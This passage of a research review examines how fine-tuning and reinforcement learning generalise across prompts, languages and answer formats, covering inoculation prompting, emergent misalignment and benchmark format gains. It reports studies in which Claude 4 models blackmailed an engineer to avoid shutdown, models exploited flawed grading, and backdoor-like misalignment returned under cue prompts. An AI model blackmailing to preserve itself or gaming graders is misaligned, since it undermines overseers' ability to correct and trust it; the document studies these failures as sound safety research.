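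According to the theory, the model picks Alice half the time at the start and always at the end, so its accuracy under A should double. It rose only from 0.40 to 0.63. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to testing the model on its most likely response instead of sampling at random. Taking the most likely response exaggerates any slight preference for one name. In preliminary tests with random sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

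The researchers also varied the set-up to see how much the result depended on its details.

| Variant | Model | Trained condition | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Different model | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Different model | Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Larger model | Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
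| Shifted answers | Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| No labels | Gemma 3 4B | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Reasoning language | Gemma 4 E4B | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

A larger model was no protection. Gemma 3 27B ended up with over 90% under one label and nothing under the other.

Refusing may be too easy a way to fail, so in the variant with shifted answers each persona instead gave the letter after the correct one (B in place of A, A in place of D). A model has to work out the right answer to do this consistently. The remaining 15% accuracy is about what one would expect from the shift. If the model picks a wrong answer 35% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the shift will turn a third of them into the correct letter, which gives about 12%. This is good evidence that the model could still solve the questions it was getting wrong.

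In the variant without labels, the two conditions used different kinds of question. Alice answered the science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions from the RACE-Middle dataset, and Bob did the opposite. Training on reading comprehension alone reduced the science score to zero. The model therefore doesn't need an artificial tag if it can tell two kinds of task apart by their content. This variant is less controlled than the others because its two conditions don't contain the same questions.

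The variant most relevant to multilingual models replaced the names with the language of the reasoning trace. One policy reasoned in English, answering under A and refusing under B, while the other reasoned in Chinese, refusing under A and answering under B. Barzdukas and colleagues made the Chinese examples by having the model translate its own English reasoning, so that the traces would reflect what the model could do. After fine-tuning, the model reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time under either label. Reinforcement learning under B, again with a reward only for the final answer, raised those rates to 97% under B and 95% under A. Accuracy under A fell because the Chinese-reasoning policy refused there.

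A reward that ignores the language of reasoning can thus change that language almost completely, even for prompts that training never used. But this variant does not test whether a model can solve problems in Chinese. The link between Chinese reasoning and refusal under A existed only because the researchers created it. The variant was also harder to set up than the versions with names, and the researchers had to revise how they built the reasoning traces before fine-tuning produced a stable mixture.

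Two larger experiments tested whether broader training would help. One used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under a different set of three labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the only policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E.

In the other, the labels were years from 2024 to 2027, and the policies were to answer up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse after that. Training on 2025 shifted the model mostly to the policy with the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 shifted it to the one with the 2026 cutoff. Each round corrected the model's behavior on the year it covered but left accuracy on 2027 at zero.

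By analogy, a developer who adds one language at a time might fix each language and learn little about the next. But the result of these experiments was almost inevitable, because none of the policies answered under all six labels and none answered in 2027, so changing the weights could not produce a model that did. The experiments do not test what happens when a general policy competes with narrow ones.

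### Would ordinary training produce such a mixture?

Barzdukas and colleagues present their models only as proof that such failures are possible, and they warn in the ICLR version of the work, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, that the construction may not resemble natural failures. Their mechanism could cause a gap between languages in an ordinary model only if the model contained distinct policies before reinforcement learning starts, at least one of those policies did well on the training prompts and badly elsewhere, and training favoured that policy over a general one.

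Ordinary pretraining data does produce mixtures of a sort. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on several collections of solved mathematics problems. Two of these, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contained solutions written as computer code in distinct styles, and a third contained solutions in ordinary prose. The trained models used all the styles. Reinforcement learning on school arithmetic then narrowed them to one style, usually within one pass through the training questions.

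Training usually favored the most accurate style, as the theory predicts, but not always. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM style, and training moved it to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar split and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but training moved it to OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. A theory that assumes fixed policies would not predict this, so the policies probably changed during training.

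Settling on one style did not limit these models to the kind of problem they were trained on. After reinforcement learning on school arithmetic alone, a billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The important difference from Alice and Bob is that none of the styles was tied to refusing other questions. All the training data was about mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues list multilingual data as still to be tried.

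The formula also assumes that a policy's weight doesn't depend on the prompt. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show that a real model can adapt its choice of policy to the prompt. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others did the reverse. Each sample solution worked either forwards from the start or backwards from the end, at random. After fine-tuning, the model solved only about 80% of the problems because it often picked the less suitable method. Reinforcement learning on longer problems of both types raised accuracy to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned to match the method to the type of problem. Accuracy was also nearly perfect when only 10% of the training problems asked for the starting number.

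In the Alice and Bob experiment, by contrast, training under A also changed which name the model used under B, probably because there were no prompts with label B to counteract the change. If so, even a small share of Danish problems might stop English training from displacing a policy that Danish needs. But the model in *Select and Improve* had already learned a good method for each type of problem. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned it on forward solutions only, reinforcement learning produced essentially no improvement on the problems that called for working backwards.

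Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls this a prominent view and gives one reason for it. After reinforcement learning, a model beats its earlier version when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the earlier version often catches up when each gets many. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw no new methods emerge in their experiments. In contrast, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a controlled study in which pretraining supplied only weak ingredients, such as single steps and short chains of them, and reinforcement learning combined these into new strategies. If that happens in large models too, training could produce a general policy that was missing at the start. The identification argument would still apply, since a new strategy that works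 only in English gets as much reward on English prompts as one that works in every language.

Measurements of ordinary training suggest much smaller effects than a fall to zero. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, with plain GRPO and tested it on seven benchmarks, using the training template and others with the same meaning. The trained model scored 2.9 points lower on average when the template changed, while the original model's average stayed the same. For a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the average drop after training was 1.3 points.

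The largest loss was on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 43.0% to 48.1% with the training template, but with other templates the trained model scored 41.4%, slightly below the original model's 42.4%. The gain on PathVQA therefore depended entirely on the template. Some of the other templates also asked for the answer in a different place, so part of the loss may come from answers that the extractor missed rather than worse reasoning about the images.

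## When does trained behaviour depend on the prompt it was trained with?

On PathVQA, a model's gain from training vanished when the template changed, but much of what models learn carries over to new prompts. The wording of the training prompt can determine which behaviours carry over, as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took English school arithmetic questions and rewrote the sample answers in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping them correct, so that the two traits always occurred together. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when it answered ordinary chat questions.

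The researchers then repeated the training with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message. Every example began with "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed this line for the test, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training line was "You always capitalize your responses." instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training questions and answers were identical in all three runs.

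Asking for Spanish during training thus made the model less likely to use it afterwards. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting, which is meant to keep an unwanted trait in the training data from becoming the model's default behaviour. It also works when the traits occur in separate examples. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French.

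### Why asking for a trait can stop it from spreading

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the sample answer. The model gives every possible next token a score, $z$, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token currently has probability $p$, the upward push on its score is

$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

Suppose a model would start its answer in Spanish 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt, but 95% of the time when told to speak Spanish. The push towards Spanish is 0.99 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so training with the instruction teaches the model little about speaking Spanish. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so training still teaches those.

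The learning curves fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and tracked the log probability of ten responses under a neutral system prompt. Each response showed only one of the two traits. Log probability is 0 for a response the model is certain to give, and falls as the response becomes less likely. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the log probability of capitalised English responses quickly rose to nearly 0, while that of Spanish responses without capitals levelled off early.

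In a further test, the researchers first taught the model to write in capitals under one invented name and in Spanish under another. They then used each name as the inoculation prompt. The name linked to Spanish worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, which suggests that a prompt works through what the model already associates with it. The name linked to capitals had a weaker effect. Spanish responses without capitals became more likely, as intended, but levelled off at a log probability of about −5, or less than 1%.

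One side effect didn't fit. In GPT-4.1, though not in Qwen, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the capitals, which the prompt never mentioned.

### Prompts that confine everything

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers a likely reason for such side effects. If every training example has the same prompt, everything the model learns may come to depend on that prompt, including the traits the developer wants to keep. Inoculation would then look more selective than it is, because the test always removes the training prompt.

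To check, they trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." This sentence contains no instruction to show a trait, so it shouldn't make one less surprising. If a trait is still weaker when the sentence is absent, the change of prompt is the likely cause. They also replaced some fixed inoculation prompts with thousands of rephrasings, so that no single wording accompanied every example.

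They applied these variations to seven set-ups from earlier work, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress. Several involve emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. In those set-ups, the narrow behaviour is the trait to keep and the wider misbehaviour is the one to suppress. The table gives the researchers' own ratings of the evidence.

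| Set-up | Irrelevant prompt weakens a trait | Fixed inoculation prompt weakens both traits | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Exploiting flawed grading | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
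| Short programming tasks | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasion and toxicity | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

With the pairs of styles, a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed the wanted style along with the unwanted one. Irrelevant prompts fully suppressed both styles too when the test also left out a neutral phrase that normally preceded each question. In the Spanish-and-capitals set-up, however, irrelevant prompts strengthened both traits on ordinary chat questions, which surprised the researchers. A fixed prompt can therefore confine what a model learns, but it doesn't always. Each result comes from a single training run, so the moderate ratings deserve some caution.

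Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt showed less emergent misalignment when tested with another bland prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports a similar effect for one defence against unwanted traits. Changing the system prompt between training and testing cut the remaining trait score from 33.3 to 4.8, but lowered the score of a model without any defence by only 6.7.

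Rephrasing the prompt helps, but it also weakens inoculation. In the French and playful experiment, it restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. With insecure code, it removed all the protection against emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke conclude that part of inoculation's apparent success comes from the change of prompt, but they can't say how much. Some of the inoculation prompts also asked for exactly what the examples taught, which left the model almost nothing to learn. Rephrasing also leaves the special markers around a system prompt unchanged, and a model can tie its behaviour to those.

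### Adding examples that show the contrast

If every training example has the same prompt, none shows what the model should do without that prompt, just as all-English training doesn't show what it should do in other languages. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues supply such examples through stratified inoculation prompting. Examples that contain the unwanted trait keep the inoculation prompt, while a small set of clean examples, which contain only the wanted trait, gets a variety of other prompts.

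In their version of the capitals experiment, the model should learn to answer in French without capitals. The clean examples come with four kinds of prompt:

- a neutral one, such as a request to be a supportive assistant
- an unrelated fact about snow leopards
- an instruction to use only lowercase letters
- an explicit instruction to ignore the request for capitals

The neutral and unrelated prompts show that the model should respond in French in ordinary contexts. The last two show that it should not write in capitals when a prompt merely looks like the inoculation prompt.

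The method needs little clean data. Of 5,000 training positions, 3,750 went to examples with both traits, and the researchers repeated 250 distinct clean examples to fill the other 1,250. On average across five pairs of traits, this mix reduced leakage (the unwanted trait appearing under prompts that don't ask for it) to about the level of a model trained only on clean examples. It also preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did.

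Giving all the clean examples a single neutral prompt brought back much of the wanted trait but reduced leakage only modestly. Using all four kinds of prompt with the same examples reduced leakage further, even under kinds of prompt that were left out of training. Repeating the same clean examples mainly reduced leakage, whereas fully preserving the wanted trait took a larger number of different examples.

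Putting contaminated examples in the clean set by mistake brought the unwanted trait back, while mistakenly inoculating clean examples did little harm. A developer who isn't sure about an example should therefore inoculate it. Getting clean examples at all is harder than sorting them. The researchers built theirs so that the two traits were easy to separate, and they tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the boundary might not persist after later reinforcement learning.

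### Behaviour that returns with the right cue

Tests that lack a cue can miss a trait that the model has tied to that cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three made models look much safer on standard questions, but the models still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the bad training data.

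For example, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python string. With that prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards worked better, with a rate of 0.41% under the same prompt.

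A prompt could trigger an inoculated behaviour even if it meant the opposite of the training prompt. After training with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought back a suppressed persona in some runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar leak with an invented token as the marker. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that prompts bring a behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had in training.

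Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this, because the model trains on answers it has written itself. Dubiński and colleagues imitated that condition with supervised fine-tuning on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When tested with the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. When tested with similar or opposite prompts, it showed no misalignment after training on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a reliable fix.

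These researchers planted the bad behaviour on purpose. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental links in commercial models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose and often its own formatting, and a model can learn to associate the formatting with the purpose. For example, a model might reject a true fact because of the question's format. This is closer to a lost capability than a preference for capitals is, because the model gets a question wrong that it could otherwise answer correctly.

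### Training on the test

Anthropic had the same problem with its own safety training. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of plain chats, whereas the scenarios had the model act on its own through software tools. Good behaviour in chats had not fully carried over to tool use. The models also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

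Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a temptation similar to the one in the test reduced its rate of misaligned actions on that test from 22% to only 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons for declining reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But this training didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. The developers had mostly improved the score on one test and made that test less useful for finding problems.

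Training worked better with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model itself is not given a reason to misbehave. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

The unfamiliar format probably wasn't the only cause, because the quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate on the original test was 19%. Their reinforcement learning experiments offer a cleaner comparison. These left the users' messages unchanged but added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need and made the system prompts more varied. Results on the blackmail scenarios and similar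 tests improved somewhat faster, which suggests that varying only the context around a task can help.

### Eleven ways to ask one Danish question

The evidence so far is mostly about style and conduct, but Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a skill in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*. The skill was recognising offensive posts in Danish. They wrote eleven prompts for this task, fine-tuned four models separately on each prompt, and tested each fine-tuned version on the other ten prompts.

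Versions trained to choose between A and B, or to fill in a blank, barely transferred to the other prompts. Versions trained on prompts about meaning, such as what the post was trying to do or how its target would see it, transferred better. Which prompt transferred best depended on the model.

The near-zero scores may largely reflect replies the grading program couldn't read, rather than a total loss of skill. The study uses F1, a score that combines the share of offensive posts a model finds with the share of its "offensive" labels that are correct. A model that finds no offensive posts scores zero. The grading program counted every unreadable reply as "not offensive", so a version trained to answer A or B scores zero if it keeps replying "A" to a question that calls for *ja* or *nej*, even if it can still classify the posts correctly. Even before fine-tuning, 86% to 98% of replies to the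 fill-in prompt were unreadable.

The main experiments, which trained every model on a plain yes-or-no question, had more mixed results. On a test with equal numbers of offensive and harmless posts, Gemma scored 0.84 with its training question but 0.38 when asked which group the post targeted. Llama scored higher with the unfamiliar question (0.79) than with its training question (0.64). The test had only 85 posts, so small differences mean little. The study is good evidence that a model trained on a narrow answer format can keep using it when the question changes, but it can't show how much of the underlying skill failed to transfer.

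### From spreadsheets to software

Training can also transfer much further than to a reworded prompt. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules. None involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

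Across 731 software tasks, the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed. The overall scores imply that it also failed about 35 that the original had solved. A net gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. The trained model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as the original.

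Ritchie and colleagues suggest that long office tasks teach a model to keep track of its goals and check its work, which is useful in any field. The variety of the tasks may also have helped. They covered 27 categories, and a trick tied to one spreadsheet tool would have worked in only a few of them. This explanation is plausible, but the study used one model and one training run, and it didn't vary the features of the tasks to see which ones mattered.

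The gain may also come from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6. It may have picked up some of Kimi's general working habits. The researchers report no separate software score for that stage. Office work and software engineering are also more alike than they sound, because both require the model to work through a long task with tools. The study shows transfer to a new subject, which is different from transfer to a new prompt format or language.

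ChatGPT provides an unplanned case of broad transfer. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* traces the model's increasing use of goblin metaphors to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only in the Nerdy condition, but the behaviour spread beyond it, according to a company passage quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Later training may have contributed to the spread.

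### What separates the cases

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed and tested the explanation that a model has a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Under this explanation, training with a prompt close to the default changes the shared persona, so the effects spread to other prompts, while training with a distinctive prompt has more local effects.

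They fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, one of them mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts each. That made 120 trained models. For each, they measured how narrowly the behaviour generalised:

$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average of } B(\text{other prompts})$$

$B$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour under a given prompt. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 5% elsewhere has a $\Delta$ of 55 points. Before training, the researchers had also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further a prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour generalised, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity, but the measurements are of distance.)

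A correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the distance itself. They trained Qwen3-4B to respond to web text under a "Playful Mentor" prompt just as it would without one. Behaviours later trained under that prompt spread much more widely. For a habit of exploiting flawed grading, $\Delta$ fell from 18.5 points to about zero. They could also make a behaviour spread less. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" normally led the model to mention goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Adding a penalty for changing the model's default responses cut the rate under other prompts to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%.

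This is the best evidence here on why some behaviour stays with its prompt, but distance from the default leaves much unexplained. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality was presumably some way from its default, yet the mentions of goblins still spread beyond it. Distance also doesn't explain why varied training prompts help, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues found even when the examples stayed the same. In the Danish study, the required form of the answer seems to have mattered more than any persona.

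If the persona account also applies to languages, training on plain English prompts should spread fairly well to Danish ones, as long as the model behaves as much the same assistant in both. However, Zhao, Wu and colleagues varied only the system prompt, and they leave open whether the pattern extends to contexts that a conversation or document sets implicitly.

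## How much of a measured gain is only answer format?

A grading program that misses correct answers can make a model look worse after training, as may have happened with PathVQA and the Danish posts. It can also make a model look better if training teaches the model to put its answers where the program looks for them. Lyu measured this format gain in models that other groups had trained and released.

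### Two readings of the same outputs

Lyu worked with pairs of models. Each pair consists of a base model and the RL model that reinforcement learning produced from it, mostly with mathematics problems. Both models answer the same multiple-choice questions, and two answer extractors then score the stored outputs. One extractor comes from public evaluation or training code. Lyu wrote the other, called the fixed extractor, to accept a stated answer from either model, whether it is in a box or in the text. The comparison uses four quantities:

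- The reported gain is the RL model's accuracy minus the base model's, using the public extractor.
- The fixed-extractor gain is the same difference, using the fixed extractor.
- The format gain is the reported gain minus the fixed-extractor gain.
- The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain.

The question about the runner's average speed comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On 500 of these questions, the RL model scored 30.6 points higher than its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, when the extractor read only boxed answers. With the fixed extractor, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points. The format gain is therefore 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

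The remaining 9.8 points probably still overstate the gain. The fixed extractor looks for a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. If it finds none, it counts the answer as wrong, because skipping such questions could raise a model's accuracy by leaving out the hard ones. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the RL model's. The base model often wrote out a whole option, such as "B) The dog becomes ill", which the fixed extractor doesn't recognise. When other language models graded both models' responses to 80 of the questions, they judged each model correct 90% of the time.

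### The result for four pairs of models

Lyu repeated this on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad sets of exam questions, with more pairs, prompts and public extractors. Four pairs of 7B models showed a clear gain that the fixed extractor could also read, in 46 combinations of pair, test, prompt and public extractor. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, of which 4.0 remained with the fixed extractor. Lyu divided the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, so that combinations with tiny gains would count for little. The resulting format share was 82% (95% interval: 77% to 87%). The interval reflects only chance variation in which questions were in the test, not differences between models.

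Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its results needed an independent check. Two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each response, and a third settled their disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77%, compared with 82% from the fixed extractor, but the sample was too small to show whether the two figures differ. The readers found some answers that the extractor had missed, and these were correct more often for the RL models. No human has checked the readings.

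The gain arises because reinforcement learning moves answers from the text into `\boxed{}`. Among the multiple-choice outputs that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of those from base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from RL models. Some outputs lacked a box only because they reached the length limit, but this doesn't explain the difference, since the rates were 34.7% and 81.9% on questions where neither model reached the limit. On ordinary mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed 96% to 97% of their answers, and extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain.

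The size of the reported gain also depends on which public extractor is used, even for identical outputs. These are the results for the 500 ARC-Challenge questions:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |
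| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |

Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the base models often answered without one anyway.

### Where the 82% applies

The four pairs all come from one family of releases, SimpleRL, and three of them, built on Qwen models, account for nearly all of the reported gain. Lyu also tested Qwen2.5-32B against a version trained with another recipe, DAPO. The format share for this pair was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When asked to box its answers, the 32B base model already did so in 99.2% of its outputs, so training could add little. Without that request, the DAPO model boxed only 14.8% of its answers. Lyu had said beforehand that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7B and below. The pair differs from the others in size, training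 recipe and developer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

All 46 combinations use multiple-choice questions outside the training domain. Other kinds of test gave too few stable results to tell whether the format gain comes from the unfamiliar subject or from the multiple-choice form. The 82% is also not an estimate for any published score, because Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' developers don't use them for. Published scores could still contain a format gain, since 13 of 17 sets of such results in recent model releases came from extracting answers from generated text.

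Format gain can also be large within the training domain if the required format is unfamiliar. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained models on GSM8K, the English arithmetic problems from which MGSM was drawn, and asked for the answer after four hash signs. A strict program accepted only answers in that position, while a lenient one took the last number in the response if it found no answer there.

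| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |

Before training, rewording the prompt raised the 1.5B Qwen model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%. The strict gain from training then shrank to 20.1 points, while the lenient gain hardly changed, at 3.9 points. The lenient program can extract the wrong number, so in three settings Chang and colleagues had people identify the model's final answer. In all three, the strict gain was larger than the gain in correct answers.

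### When a missing box hides a missing answer

A rise in boxing isn't enough to prove a format gain. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained a model on English and eight Indian languages with GRPO. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 34.8 points, while the share of answers in a box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%. Let $b$ be the share of boxed answers, and let $c$ and $u$ be the accuracy of boxed and unboxed answers. The score is then

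$$S = bc + (1-b)u$$

Accuracy among boxed answers rose only slightly, from 91.1% to 92.6%. If it had stayed at 91.1%, the increase in boxed answers alone would have added (0.916 − 0.552) × 91.1, or about 33 points, which is 95% of the gain.

This looks like Lyu's result, but Lyu's fixed extractor read the answers outside the box and this calculation doesn't. Before training, the grader gave credit to only 1.5% of the unboxed answers. The rest may have been correct answers that it couldn't read, or they may have been wrong or unfinished. In the second case, the model learned to solve more problems and boxed its solutions as usual. Raj and colleagues point out that only regrading all the responses could settle this, which they haven't done.

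*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) reports a gain that barely depended on the choice of scorer. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and scored the same answers with three programs that used different matching rules and two language-model judges. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right. The gain was 28 to 33 points under every scorer, and the scorers never differed by more than 1.1 points on the same trained model. One reason may be that the model had already learned to follow instructions before this training.

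The scores before training are suspiciously low. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the same starting model solved about 92% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt under lenient scoring. GSM8K makes up 1,319 of Fetanat's 1,819 problems, so that rate would give a score of about 67% even if the model failed everything else. Yet the model scored only 61% to 65% under Fetanat's five scorers, with 32 attempts. The prompt or the settings may have spoiled many of the original responses. The scorers' agreement makes an extractor error unlikely, but they can also agree on spoiled responses, so part of the gain could still come from learning to produce a usable response.

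An older experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), found evidence of gains both from answer format and from something else. Accuracy rose along with the number of boxed answers, but on some tests it kept rising after that number levelled off.

### Gains that no answer extractor could produce

Some tests don't involve finding a final answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems whose prompts asked for a boxed answer. They then tested it on mathematics, science, programming and open-ended conversation.

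| Test | Scoring method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Running the code | 58.5% | 82.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | Running the code | 44.1% | 61.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Language-model judge | 4.3% | 29.9% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | Language-model judge | 26.5% | 64.2% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | Extracted answer | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Extracted answer | 43.4% | 43.4% |

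Putting answers in a box cannot explain the programming or conversation gains, because the code had to pass tests when it ran and the judge compared whole responses with those of another model. These four results are therefore better evidence of transfer than a gain on a multiple-choice test would be. There was no gain on GPQA-Diamond, the only multiple-choice test here.

Answer extraction seems to explain little of the change in the MATH500 score. Yin and colleagues used a language model, fixed rules and some manual checking to sort the wrong answers by cause. Responses with correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% to 0.6% of all responses, while those with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Format accounts for 1.2 of the 8.2 points gained. The reasoning errors include responses that got stuck repeating themselves, so some of the other 7.0 points may come from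 less repetition.

The programming and conversation gains may also include improvements in form, even though those tests don't use an answer extractor. The model's HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, then reached 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each model learned the response format. They also repaired code in which the model had typed the symbols for a line break instead of an actual line break. This repair raised the MBPP score of a larger base model, Qwen3-8B, from 9.8% to 43.1%, but added less than a point after training. With the repair, Qwen3-8B gained 22.6 points from mathematics training, compared with the roughly 55 it would have gained without it.

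In conversation, the base model often failed to stop, hitting the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after training. A judge would probably mark down an answer that breaks off or rambles. The same training improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less, and that model had already been trained to respond to users. Its scores rose by 1.8 points on HumanEval, 5.2 on MBPP, 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. This fits the idea that much of the Qwen model's improvement came from learning to give complete, usable responses. But the Llama model also gained less on MATH500, so it may simply have learned less from the training.

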